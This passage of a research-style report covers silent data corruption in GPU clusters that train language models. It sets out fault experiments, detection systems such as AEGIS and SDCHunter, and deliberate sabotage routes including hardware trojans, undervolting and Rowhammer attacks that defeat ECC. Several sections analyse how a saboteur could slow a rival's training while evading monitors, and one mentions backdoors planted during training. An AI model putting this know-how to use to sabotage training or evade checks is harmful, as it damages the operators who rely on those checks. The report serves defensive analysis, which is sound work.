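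Defects that corrupted up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but harm appeared at rates of 5% and above. Faults that began early in training did more damage than later ones. Some runs had isolated spikes and recovered, while others had so many NaNs that the loss kept rising. In other runs, the loss settled at a worse level without any NaNs, or looked normal while the parameters gradually moved away from those of the healthy model.

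The experiments give conflicting results on which part of a training step is most vulnerable. Altenbernd's team found that errors in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, did much less harm than errors in the backward pass, where the software computes gradients. In *LLM-PRISM*, forward-pass errors were among the most harmful, while errors in the parameters' own gradients were mostly harmless. Differences between the set-ups may explain this. Altenbernd's team corrupted individual inputs on one GPU, with no gradients from other machines to dilute a bad one. The GPT-2 runs averaged gradients across GPUs, and the injected patterns could corrupt whole blocks of output.

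### Damage that the loss hardly shows

A normal loss does not guarantee an undamaged model. *LLM-PRISM* tested some of the larger GPT-2 models on two language tasks, one about children's books and one about what pronouns refer to. Models that had recovered from spikes or drifted gradually had almost normal perplexity but scored somewhat lower than fault-free models. This conflicts with the fine-tuning results from real defective servers, where most models scored as well as the healthy one. GPT-2 is a weak model by current standards, and small differences in its test scores could partly be due to chance.

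Xia and colleagues looked for the parts of a model where an error would be hardest to notice. They corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of training steps, in two models with about 130 million parameters each. One candidate was attention, in which the model computes a query for each word, compares it with a key for each of the other words, and uses the results to decide how much weight each word gets. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first, because the function that converts the comparisons into weights compresses extreme values. By the end of the run, however, they had left the largest lasting change of any forward-pass errors. Errors in several other parts caused bigger jumps that faded.

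A careful saboteur would want that kind of fault, but the lasting change may have been too small to matter. The team compared it with the variation between healthy runs, whose final losses differed by less than 0.0005. A change several times larger than that can still make no practical difference.

The same researchers did greater damage with very few errors. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 from random starting values on six GPUs, and injected errors on one GPU 813 times during an 814-step stretch. Corrupting only ten numbers per injection raised the final loss by 0.017, a 1.7% increase in perplexity. For Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.023. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per injection, both runs broke down completely.

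Most of the harm from the ten-number injections came through the gradients. The team tried multiplying all gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass and dividing them by the same factor before the update. This scaling doesn't change a correct update, but it leaves fewer exponent bits at 0 while the gradients are exposed to errors, so a flip is more likely to shrink a number than enlarge it. The scaling alone removed 98% of the increase in Llama's final loss and 95% of the increase in Qwen's.

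### The trade-off between harm and concealment

A saboteur who wants to slow a rival's training has to do enough damage to matter without prompting the victim to remove the faulty machine. Small errors are easy to hide, but most of them do little harm to training. Large or frequent errors set training back more, but they also cause spikes, NaNs and enormous gradients.

A rough calculation shows how difficult this is. Suppose each fault delays training by 35 steps, the middle of the range Altenbernd's team found. To slow a run by 10%, a saboteur would need one fault about every 350 steps, or about every two hours if a step takes 20 seconds. At ByteDance's natural rate of about one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, faults would slow the run by only 0.1%, if each incident were a single fault of this kind. Nobody has tested whether the 35-step figure holds for a large cluster. One defective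 GPU can also naturally produce errors many times a day. But a dozen damaging faults every day would give engineers plenty of chances to notice.

How much a company notices depends on what it can compare the run with. The researchers knew what the loss should have been because they had trained the same model without faults. A company training a new model usually has no fault-free run for comparison. Zheng and colleagues found that moving a training job from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did, so a small deterioration could easily be mistaken for an effect of the set-up.

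A small increase in loss can also amount to a lot of wasted computing. In the 10,000-step experiments, an increase of about 0.1 was equivalent to losing 30–40% of the run, because the loss falls slowly late in training. This is the best argument that hidden errors could do serious damage. But it would be hard for a saboteur to cause such an increase without repeated spikes. The faults in those experiments caused sudden jumps in the size of the parameter updates.

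The models in all these experiments are also much smaller than the largest ones in use, and the results show no clear trend with size. In Altenbernd's experiments, the largest model had the smallest increase in loss, while in *LLM-PRISM*, perplexity changed more often in the larger model (13.8% of FP16 runs) than in the smaller one (11.0%). The number of machines probably matters more. Because averaging dilutes an error on one GPU, a saboteur in a large cluster would have to use enormous errors, which are easier to notice, or corrupt many machines, which requires much wider access.

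All these experiments used real defects or errors with a large random element, whereas a saboteur could choose each error for its effect. Research on trained models shows how much that choice can matter. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that flipping random bits in the stored parameters of a 125-million-parameter model caused catastrophic failure in only 26 of 500 trials. *SBFA* (2025) reduced a language model's accuracy to almost zero by flipping one carefully selected bit. A collapse that severe would be easy to notice. Less damaging flips can be noticeable too, because some make the model produce blank lines or spaces unusually often, according to *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026).

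Attacks during training can be subtler. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes how a minority of machines can disrupt or steer training by making small, coordinated changes to their gradients that stay within normal variation. A defence in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) restored full accuracy against this kind of attack on small image-recognition tasks, including when attackers controlled 24 of 50 machines. A saboteur is unlikely to control that large a share of a commercial cluster.

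An attacker may also have aims other than slowing learning. *FooBaR* (2021) shows that making a processor skip instructions during training can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can exploit once the model is in use. The loss and ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal it. The experiments with random errors give a reasonable picture of natural faults, but they probably understate what a skilled attacker with precise control could do.

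### When the search costs more than the damage

The trade-off changes if the saboteur wants to waste the victim's time, because the errors then don't have to be hidden. A visible loss spike helps the saboteur as long as the engineers cannot find its cause.

Zheng and colleagues used ByteDance's records of manual support work to compare the computing needed to repeat spoiled training with the computing needed to find the faulty GPU by rerunning the job. The table gives both estimates as shares of a full training run.

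| How often the fault shows itself | Repeating spoiled training | Finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 290% |

If a fault appears every time, finding it and repeating the spoiled training both take very little computing. If it appears 1% of the time, finding it takes 26 times as much computing as repeating the training. At 0.01%, the search would use nearly as much computing as three complete training runs, while the spoiled work amounts to 1.5% of a run.

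The search effort rises exactly tenfold from each row to the next, which suggests that the researchers calculated it from a simple rule instead of measuring five cases. The rule is sensible, since a fault that appears a tenth as often takes about ten times as many repetitions to catch. But no company would devote three training runs to finding one GPU. It would replace a batch of suspect machines or tolerate the occasional spike, so the bottom row is better read as showing that this search method has become impractical.

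The table also leaves out the engineers' time. They can spend weeks looking for a software bug that doesn't exist, and they could make matters worse by changing settings unrelated to the problem. A saboteur may therefore achieve more with a rare fault that resembles a software bug than with one that slightly degrades the model.

This advantage depends on the victim having poor diagnostic tools. ByteDance cut its debugging time by 70% after it made training deterministic. With an automated replay system, it now usually identifies the defective GPU in under an hour. A saboteur who tampered with only that GPU would then have to start again on another machine.

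## How operators find a faulty GPU, and what their tests miss

Manufacturers and operators test a GPU before it leaves the factory, when it arrives in the data centre, at intervals during its service, while it trains a model, and after something goes wrong. The early tests run standard calculations and miss many of the defects that later disrupt training. Checks on the training work itself catch more, because they repeat a calculation on the same GPU or another machine and compare the results. A mismatch can identify a faulty GPU, but it can't show how the GPU became faulty.

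### Tests outside training

The manufacturer first puts a new chip through burn-in, running it hard so that weak parts fail early. The data centre then runs its own tests, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* describes the routine at one cloud platform. Once technicians have installed a server, the platform stress-tests the links between its chips and then the chips' computing units. It also trains a small language model on the server and compares the output with stored correct values. The platform repeats these tests whenever a customer returns a server, but a customer training a large model may keep the same servers for months. Some of the 15 defective servers in that study had passed at first and began to fail only after a period of training.

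At ByteDance, testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the confirmed cases. No test can try every input. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and testing them all at two billion multiplications a second would take about 290 years, at a single voltage and temperature. A test can also miss an intermittent fault by chance. If the fault appears in a fraction p of runs, then n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of catching it takes about 3/p runs. ByteDance's rarest faults appeared once in 100 million replays, so a 95% chance of catching one would take about 300 million runs.

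GPU makers supply their own diagnostic programs. Nvidia's is called Extended Utility Diagnostics, and Wan and colleagues report that it finds 70% of the GPUs with silent corruption in ByteDance's clusters. It typically takes several hours per GPU, during which the GPU can't be used for training. In one case the engineers needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find machines that miscalculated only with certain types of data.

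Meta keeps testing machines throughout their service. Its Fleetscanner system runs targeted tests while a machine is down for maintenance, such as a repair or a firmware upgrade, and reaches the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. A GPU that became faulty just after a scan could corrupt nearly two months of work before the next scan. A faster system, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days.

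Meta's third system, Hardware Sentinel, works without tests by analysing the errors that applications raise in the operating system and looking for patterns tied to a particular processor core. Meta reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%. But when Zheng and colleagues applied it to ByteDance's GPUs, it found only 17.5% of the defective ones, fewer than any of the offline tests they tried. The method can detect a fault only if it causes a visible error, and many faulty GPUs return a wrong number without raising one.

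### The checksum test

Software can check a matrix multiplication without doing it twice. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, traces the method to a 1984 paper by Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham. Suppose a GPU has to multiply A by B:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     AB = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |          | 43  50 |
```

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. The software can get the same totals without using AB by adding up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by that pair to get 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the GPU had returned 54 instead of 50, the second row would have added up to 97 instead of 93, and the mismatch would have exposed the error.

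*V-ABFT* (2026) describes an extension that also locates the wrong entry. The software repeats the check but counts the second column twice. The second row should give 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but with the faulty entry it gives 151, a mismatch of 8. Dividing 8 by the first mismatch of 4 gives 2, so the error is in column 2, and subtracting 4 from that entry restores the correct value.

The check adds little computation because multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, while the extra totals take only about n². Even when the arithmetic is exact, it misses some errors. Errors of +4 and −4 in the same row cancel out. If something alters A or B before the multiplication starts, both calculations use the altered numbers and their results match.

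Rounding causes a bigger problem in practice. Between 256 and 512, for example, bfloat16 can store only even numbers, so a correct entry of 301 becomes 300. These differences add up over a row of several thousand entries, so the two totals disagree even on a healthy GPU. The software needs a threshold high enough to ignore rounding but low enough to catch real errors.

The classical threshold is K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative gap between neighbouring numbers in the format. Its derivation holds only if K × u is at most 0.01. With K = 4,096, a common size in language models, K × u is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers, which is within that limit, but about 32 for bfloat16, which is far above it.

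*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* tried the classical check on its 15 defective servers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the check raised frequent alarms on only one. In bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy servers. The researchers suggest that many real errors were too small to cross the threshold or happened outside matrix multiplication. The check may also have suppressed some faults by slowing the work and reducing the strain on the chips.

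Khosla measured the rounding noise instead of deriving a limit for it. He ran 20,000 bfloat16 multiplications on a healthy GPU, which gave about 80 million row totals to compare. He set the threshold so that a healthy GPU should raise a false alarm about once in a million multiplications. When he flipped bits in the results, this threshold caught 304 of 400 flips in the exponent (76%) and none of 600 in the lowest bits of the fraction. Training tolerates errors as small as the missed fraction flips, but missing a quarter of the exponent flips is more serious. The test used one older GPU model and artificial errors, so the percentages may not apply to real defects.

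Even at one false alarm per million multiplications, the operator of a large cluster could not remove a machine after every alarm. If each of 10,000 GPUs did 1,000 large multiplications per training step, healthy hardware would set off about ten alarms per step.

### Checking during training

ByteDance's count of 18 incidents comes from AEGIS, a system that Lei and colleagues designed to work in two stages. A quick check during training flags suspicious calculations, and a slower check then confirms or dismisses each one. False alarms from the first check are acceptable because the second filters them out before anyone stops the job.

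For matrix multiplication, AEGIS uses the checksum test but avoids much of the rounding noise by taking its totals before the results are rounded. This is possible because the matrix units in modern GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits, and round only the final result. In an experiment with artificial errors, AEGIS detected nearly all errors as small as the typical mismatch on a healthy GPU. The same test on rounded results detected errors that reliably only when they were about 10,000 times as large. Checksums of rounded results found none of the confirmed incidents in production.

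Attention has a check of its own. The attention weights form a matrix P in which every row adds up to 1. During the backward pass, the software computes one gradient, dV, from another, dO:

dV = Pᵀ × dO

Each row of P sums to 1, so each column of dV must have the same sum as the matching column of dO. If an earlier error has left P with rows that don't sum to 1, the column sums will usually differ, so comparing them checks several steps of the calculation at once.

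A simpler check caught 12 of the 18 incidents. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculates them for the backward pass. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint and compares the fingerprints. A healthy GPU doing the same work in the same order should produce exactly the same bits, so the comparison needs no allowance for rounding. The checksum methods and related warnings caught the other six incidents, but ByteDance ran the checksums on only a sample of calculations, so these counts don't show which method is better.

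When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS saves the few numbers needed to redo the worst part of the calculation. It redoes that part later, while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data from other machines, and reports a fault only if the two results differ in any bit. AEGIS also adjusts its threshold, for example doubling it after an alarm and halving it after a quiet period.

A separate warning system compares checksum mismatches across machines doing the same kind of work. It issues a warning if one machine's mismatch is far above the others', for instance a million times the 90th percentile. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual numbers are common, and were probably false alarms.

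AEGIS slowed ByteDance's production jobs by 0.86% when it sampled its checks. With the checks fully on, the average slowdown was about 1.6% for the basic version and 2.4% for one that covers every type of matrix multiplication in training. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, a 0.86% slowdown is equivalent to losing the work of 86 GPUs. That may be more computing than the natural faults would have wasted, but AEGIS also saves engineers from long searches for the cause of a failure.

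Operators can also monitor the training run as a whole. ByteDance's software treats a fivefold jump in the loss or gradient norm as a sign of trouble. Altenbernd and colleagues propose looking for parameter updates that resemble known effects of corruption and recomputing the latest step when one appears. This adds little overhead and protected the small models they tested. But it may miss errors that leave the updates looking normal, and an operator of a large cluster would still have to find the GPU that caused the error.

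### Replaying the run after an alarm

Once a run has failed, engineers have to find one bad machine among hundreds or thousands. Wan and colleagues describe ByteDance's earlier procedure for a loss that became NaN, which started with the least demanding steps. Software ran the vendor's diagnostics and network tests, then had every machine perform the same training step on a small model and compared the results bit by bit. If all the machines passed, it restarted the job in case the problem was temporary. If the job failed again, it removed recent code changes. It replayed the job itself to look for a faulty machine only after trying these steps.

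In 19 large jobs, only 1.23% of all failures reached the replay stage. This is partly because silent corruption is rare, but also because operators try a restart before replay. If the restart happens to work, the search stops, and a GPU with an intermittent fault can stay in the cluster.

The replay used a grid to avoid testing machines one at a time. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, the software divides them into six groups of neighbours (0–3, 4–7 and so on) and runs a small version of the job on each group. In the second round, it groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six. If the group 12, 13, 14, 15 fails in the first round and the group 1, 7, 13, 19 fails in the second, the faulty machine must be machine 13.

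The two-round replay test works if there is only one faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues say is typical, and if its fault appears in both rounds. A fault that appears in 10% of replays would appear in both rounds only 1% of the time. Meta's method of testing smaller and smaller parts of the cluster has the same weakness, and Meta acknowledges that engineers can't always reproduce the corruption.

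ByteDance now uses SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues built to replay the exact work that caused the alarm. In a large cluster, engineers usually split a model's layers into stages on different machines, and each stage passes its results to the next. SDCHunter divides the cluster into two replicas and gives both the same checkpoint and training data. It takes a fingerprint of the numbers passing between stages and compares the two replicas stage by stage. If the hardware is healthy, every pair of fingerprints matches.

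When two replicas disagree, SDCHunter runs a third on spare machines and treats the one that differs from the other two as faulty. Engineers remove the suspect group of machines and restart training from a checkpoint, usually within an hour of isolating the group. SDCHunter then replays the same work on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and compares the results layer by layer. The first difference identifies the GPU that produced it. Engineers confirm the fault by replaying the work many more times on that GPU.

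SDCHunter compares in two steps because close inspection is slow. Checking only the numbers that machines send to one another added 4.3% to the running time in one test. Checking every layer added 37%, and checking after every operation added 684%, which would lengthen a search from hours to days.

The comparison also depends on healthy machines producing identical bits, so ByteDance fixes the order of calculations and communications in all its production training. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. The replay has to use the same settings as the original run, because different settings might not trigger the fault.

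Close monitoring can hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell and new NaNs appeared. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, one server rarely made errors when the researchers compared results after every part of the model, but it made errors at every step when they compared results only once per step. The extra comparisons had left the chips less busy. A suspect GPU that shows no errors under close monitoring may therefore still be faulty.

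SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents at ByteDance and cut the time to identify a defective GPU from several days to under an hour. Engineers also use it to find slow or erratic machines.

### Why the detection figures disagree

Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with other methods on GPUs that ByteDance knew to be defective, and also tested some of the methods on artificial faults.

| Method | Defective GPUs found | Artificial faults found |
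|---|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% | not tested |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% | not tested |
| PEPPA-X, a search for inputs that expose faults | 37.5% | not tested |
| Hardware Sentinel | 17.5% | not tested |
| Watching the loss or gradient norm | 25% | 16–17% |
| Watching for extreme values in the optimizer and the model's normalization | 50% | 33% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% |

The three offline tests at the top of the table missed between 62.5% and 80% of the defective GPUs. Watching the loss did no better. In the tests with artificial faults, it took an average of 127 steps to detect the faults it caught, compared with three for SDCHunter.

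SDCHunter's perfect score on real GPUs is weak evidence that it catches every faulty one. The percentages in that column are consistent with a sample of 40, the number of GPUs that SDCHunter itself had found, so a faulty GPU it missed would probably not have been in the sample. The 91% for artificial faults avoids this problem, although real defects may be harder to trigger.

Lei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on eight machines that had previously produced silent errors. They ran a training job ten times on each. AEGIS found all eight machines, while the vendor's diagnostics found two. No single check within AEGIS found every machine, which supports combining several. But AEGIS had an advantage here too, since it had originally discovered at least one of the eight faults.

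The vendor's score of two out of eight seems to conflict with the 70% recall that Wan and colleagues report for Nvidia's diagnostics. If the true recall were 70%, a score of two or lower would occur only about 1% of the time. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-screening. All eight GPUs had passed strict offline tests before they entered the training cluster, so GPUs with faults that such tests easily catch had already been excluded.

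If a diagnostic program catches 70 of 100 defective GPUs before training, the other 30 enter the cluster. If engineers later run the same program on those 30, it will catch only a few, perhaps ones whose faults have worsened or happen to show up this time. The program's detection rate would be 70% for all the defective GPUs but much lower for those that had already passed.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Wan and colleagues don't say which GPUs their 70% refers to, and Lei and colleagues describe their tests only as vendor-provided, so the two teams may have used different programs. All these figures also exclude defective GPUs that no method has found.

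The lower figure is the relevant one for an investigator, because a suspect GPU in a working cluster has usually passed the standard tests already. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a GPU is faulty, and the vendor's program catches 25% of such faults without false alarms. If the GPU passes, the chance that it is faulty falls only to 43%.

### What a mismatch proves

When two calculations that should give the same result don't match, the usual reason is defective hardware, but software can also be the cause. The bug in ByteDance's training software that looked like silent data corruption triggered AEGIS in the usual way, by making a repeated calculation differ from the original, and replacing the GPU would not have helped.

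These methods save evidence that helps an engineer reproduce the error, although none of them can detect intent. AEGIS records which operation failed and where in the matrix the error was, and Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the exact work that triggered the alarm.

The methods can also miss an error if both sides of the comparison share it. AEGIS's fingerprints compare a GPU with itself, so they would miss a defect that gives the same wrong answer every time, like the one in Core 59 at Facebook, which always got 1.1⁵³ wrong. Lei and colleagues report that all the faults they observed were inconsistent from one run to the next. That may be typical of GPUs, but a method that looks for inconsistency would miss most faults that repeat exactly.

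SDCHunter compares different machines, so it can catch a GPU that is consistently wrong, but not an error that every replica shares. Zheng and colleagues consider a shared error unlikely because defects arise independently. That assumption is reasonable for worn-out chips but poor for sabotage, because someone who altered the firmware or a shared software library across the whole cluster could make every replica wrong in the same way.

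Other checks cover part of this gap. Stored correct answers, like those the cloud platform uses, would expose a shared error if someone had recorded them on good machines. But they would check only the calculations in the test, and a saboteur could leave those alone. The checksum test doesn't need a second machine and could catch shared arithmetic mistakes, but it would not detect numbers altered before the multiplication began.

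The known-good machines that Zheng and colleagues would fall back on would need clean firmware and software, or they could share the error. If the problem were in the chip's design, the operator would need a different model of GPU. But different models often add numbers in a different order, so even healthy ones might not match bit for bit. The operator would have to allow for rounding again, and small errors within that allowance could go undetected.

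## Hardware faults made on purpose, and what inspection can find

To learn whether someone made a GPU faulty, an investigator has to examine the GPU, its firmware and its history. Researchers have shown several ways to cause hardware errors deliberately. Some leave marks that an examination could find, such as a changed circuit or an unusual run of memory errors. Others leave a chip that looks healthy or normally worn, so the investigator has to rely on records of who had access to it.

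### Faults that work the same way as natural ones

Lowering a healthy processor's voltage makes some signals arrive too late for the clock tick, as a weak transistor does. In *Plundervolt* (2020), Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used software to lower the voltage of Intel CPUs until some multiplications gave wrong results. This required administrator rights but not physical access. The chip works correctly again when the voltage returns to normal, so examining the silicon later would find nothing.

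Wear can also be deliberate. In *MAGIC* (2015), Karimi, Kanuparthi and colleagues designed a program that stresses chosen circuits in a processor to make them age unusually fast. They estimated that running it for a month would slow the processor by about 11%. A laboratory that examined such a chip would find real wear, of the same kind that ByteDance's vendor reported in GPUs after ordinary heavy use.

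Someone with physical access to a card can change it permanently. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, describes doing this to a cryptocurrency-mining card that contains the same chip as Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU. Nvidia limits the mining version through fuses, which are one-time settings in the silicon. Kate set fuses at will by disturbing the chip's voltage, and increased the card's usable memory from 8 GB to 80 GB. Kate did not test whether the same method could make a card subtly worse. Because changes to the fuses are permanent, an investigator could check for them by comparing the fuses with the manufacturer's record for that card.

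### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, usually made during design or manufacture. Three older proposals show how small the change can be.

Transistors depend on dopants, small amounts of other elements that the factory adds to the silicon. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that changing the dopants in a few transistors could fix their output at one value. The change adds no wires or transistors, so the layout looks normal. The researchers applied it to a design based on Intel's random number generator. The numbers it produced became much easier to guess but still passed the generator's self-test and standard tests of randomness.

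Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan went further in *A2* (2016) by having a working chip made. They added a tiny circuit that collects charge whenever a nearby wire switches. The charge leaks away in normal use. A program that switches the wire often enough charges the circuit fully, and the circuit then gives that program full control of the processor. None of the ordinary programs the team ran triggered the circuit.

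The third proposal is closest to covert degradation. *Process Reliability Based Trojans through NBTI and HCI Effects* (Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues, 2010) proposes altering the manufacturing process slightly so that transistors wear out early. The chips would pass the factory's tests and fail in service. To an operator, the failures would resemble the late-appearing natural faults at ByteDance, although an unusual number from one production lot might reveal the change.

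Research on detection has made real progress since then, mostly with microscopes. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) assumed that the design was trustworthy and that the risk came from outsourced manufacture and transport. The study used four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One team created ten mismatches between each chip and its design file to imitate tampering. The other team ground away the back of each chip, photographed the circuits with an electron microscope and used software to search for the mismatches.

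Puschner and colleagues' software found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, the small standard blocks that designers use to build a chip. The three it missed were among the six replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms across the four chips, 360 of them on the smallest, and someone has to check each one by eye.

The misses could have come from blurry pictures, which better microscopes would fix, or from cells that look alike. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same photographs and found that both matter. Their improved software caught every change in the original contest, but they found pairs of cells that do different things and look the same from the back of the chip, including five pairs at 28 nanometres. In most of these pairs the cells do opposite things, such as one passing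 a signal on unchanged and the other reversing it.

Dorschel and colleagues swapped two such cells in the 28-nanometre layout of a small processor. The circuit that checks whether a program may perform a restricted operation then always allowed it. They tested this in simulation and did not manufacture the chip. A single person with access to the files could make the swap while the factory followed its normal procedure. A designer who knows which cells look alike can defend against this fairly easily by not using them.

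This trojan would be less useful for corrupting AI training. A reversed signal in a multiplier would constantly give wrong answers on every chip made from the altered files, and factory tests would probably catch it. To stay hidden, the change would need a trigger that activates it only occasionally. Dorschel and colleagues expect a triggered version to need many more swapped cells, which would give an inspector more to find.

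Other defences try to prevent tampering or to detect it electrically. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on 7-nanometre designs in which 23 chip designers tried to make layouts that three attackers could not exploit. Even the best-optimized layouts kept some weaknesses. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain* reports better results from sensors built into a 28-nanometre chip. The sensors are loops of logic gates, and nearby circuits affect how fast signals travel around them. They correctly separated all the clean devices from those with a standard test trojan. However, *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that a saboteur in the factory could alter the sensors too.

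### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Trojans require access to a chip before the victim buys it, while an attack called Rowhammer requires only permission to run a program. Memory chips store each bit as a small charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program opens the same row enough times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Researchers have known about this in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

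*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 workstation GPU. The attack flipped eight bits with ECC turned off. Flipping one exponent bit in one parameter of each of five image-recognition models cut their accuracy by 56% to 80%. The attacker needs an ordinary user account and must share the GPU with the victim, as some cloud customers do.

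Nvidia advised turning on ECC in July 2025, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported. This worked against the early attacks because they flipped isolated bits, which ECC repairs. It also worked against *GPUBreach* (2026), which gave an ordinary program control of the whole machine by flipping bits in the tables that record which parts of memory a program may use.

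ECC stopped being a complete defence later that year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to flip between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four models of workstation GPU with ECC off. With so many flips, some fall within the same 16-byte block, the unit of memory that Nvidia's ECC protects. Three flips in one block can produce the same pattern of check-bit mismatches as a single flip elsewhere. The hardware then flips a fourth bit that was correct, records a successful correction and lets the program continue with corrupted data.

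On an A6000 with ECC on, the team hammered four sections of memory and got one silent error of this kind, along with 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair. Each of those 94 stopped every program on the GPU. An operator would notice a card that crashes about once an hour. The researchers also found a slower way to locate vulnerable spots without causing the crashes, which took about four days.

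The silent error leaves no trace in the crash log, but the GPU adds the false repair to its count of corrected errors, and the search for vulnerable spots adds many more. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) describes the error as leaving no trace, which is true only of the crash log. Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch for a sudden rise in the corrected-error count, though they found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The four wrong bits in one small block would also look different from the memory fault at ByteDance, where one bit changed and ECC reported nothing.

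In August 2026, Nvidia published new guidance, which OSG, a shared computing network for researchers, passed on to its members. According to OSG (2026), Nvidia now recommends that operators combine ECC with controls on which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, and that they monitor memory errors and unexpected resets. A new driver alone can't fully solve the problem because the weakness is in the memory hardware.

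So far there is no evidence that this attack works on the GPUs in large training clusters, which mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than the type of memory in the four workstation models. Lin and colleagues tested one card with HBM and saw no bit flips, but this is weak reassurance because the card may need a different access pattern. The team also planned to publish its code in November 2026, so a future attack of this kind would not be evidence that a state with unusual skills was responsible.

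### Where a saboteur could get access

The sabotage routes differ in how many GPUs they reach and what traces they leave. The costs in this table are rough judgements because nobody has published cost data for sabotage.

| Route | Access needed | Cost to the saboteur | GPUs affected | Likely traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | An insider at the chip designer or one of its suppliers | High, and years ahead of any effect | Every GPU of that model | Unexplained circuits in the design files |
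| Manufacture | Someone who can alter the factory's files or process | High skill, though one person may be enough | Every GPU from the altered files or lot | A layout that differs from the design, or altered dopants |
| Shipping | Possession of the cards | Rises with each card | Only the cards handled | Disturbed packaging, changed parts, fuses or firmware |
| Firmware | A way past the manufacturer's signature check, or its signing key | Moderate to high | From one GPU to a whole fleet | Firmware that differs from the official version, unless that version is the malicious one |
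| Operating conditions | Administrator control of voltage, clock speed or cooling | Low once inside | From one GPU to a whole cluster | Changed settings, login records, sometimes early wear |
| Programs on the GPU | An ordinary account | Low | GPUs that run the program | Memory-error counts, crashes, job records |

Tampering with the design or the factory's files affects the most chips, but the saboteur has little control over who receives them. The same GPU model may go to hundreds of customers, perhaps including the saboteur's own side. Because all the chips have the same defect, one customer who finds it can alert the others. This route makes more sense for a hidden trigger, which the saboteur can set off later, than for a constant source of errors.

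Tampering with cards during delivery lets an attacker choose the target more precisely, but it takes time with each card, and a cluster may contain tens of thousands. Altering only a few cards would cause a realistically small number of faults, but engineers would remove those cards as they found them.

Changing a GPU's operating conditions is the best way for a saboteur to imitate natural faults. An administrator could lower the voltage of one GPU for an hour, restore it, and choose another GPU the next day, leaving no altered part behind. The saboteur would have to hide the change from the cluster's own monitoring, and would leave more evidence in login records than in the hardware. An investigator who sends the GPU to a laboratory but never checks the administrators' activity would probably miss the sabotage.

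### Separating attacks from faults by their effects

Recognising an attack from the wrong numbers alone would be much easier than opening the chip. A group at the Politecnico di Torino has tried this for neural networks split between a small device, such as a car's computer, and a server. The device processes an image through the first few layers and sends the intermediate results to the server, which runs the remaining layers.

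In *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context*, Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2025) collected corrupted results from an image classifier. They produced some by simulating lasting faults in a GPU's multiplication circuits, and others by making small changes to the input images, chosen to cause misclassification. A small neural network learned to tell the two kinds apart with 93.91% accuracy.

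That version assumed that every result was already corrupted. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, added clean results as a third category. The best set-up had an F1-score of 97.84%, where 100% would mean that the classifier labelled every result correctly. The check added a computing overhead of 31%, far more than ByteDance's checks did during training.

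These two kinds of corruption look different because a faulty circuit damages the blocks of output it calculates, while a manipulated image passes through working circuits and has effects that follow the structure of the network. In the Torino experiments, "attack" always meant a manipulated image processed on healthy hardware.

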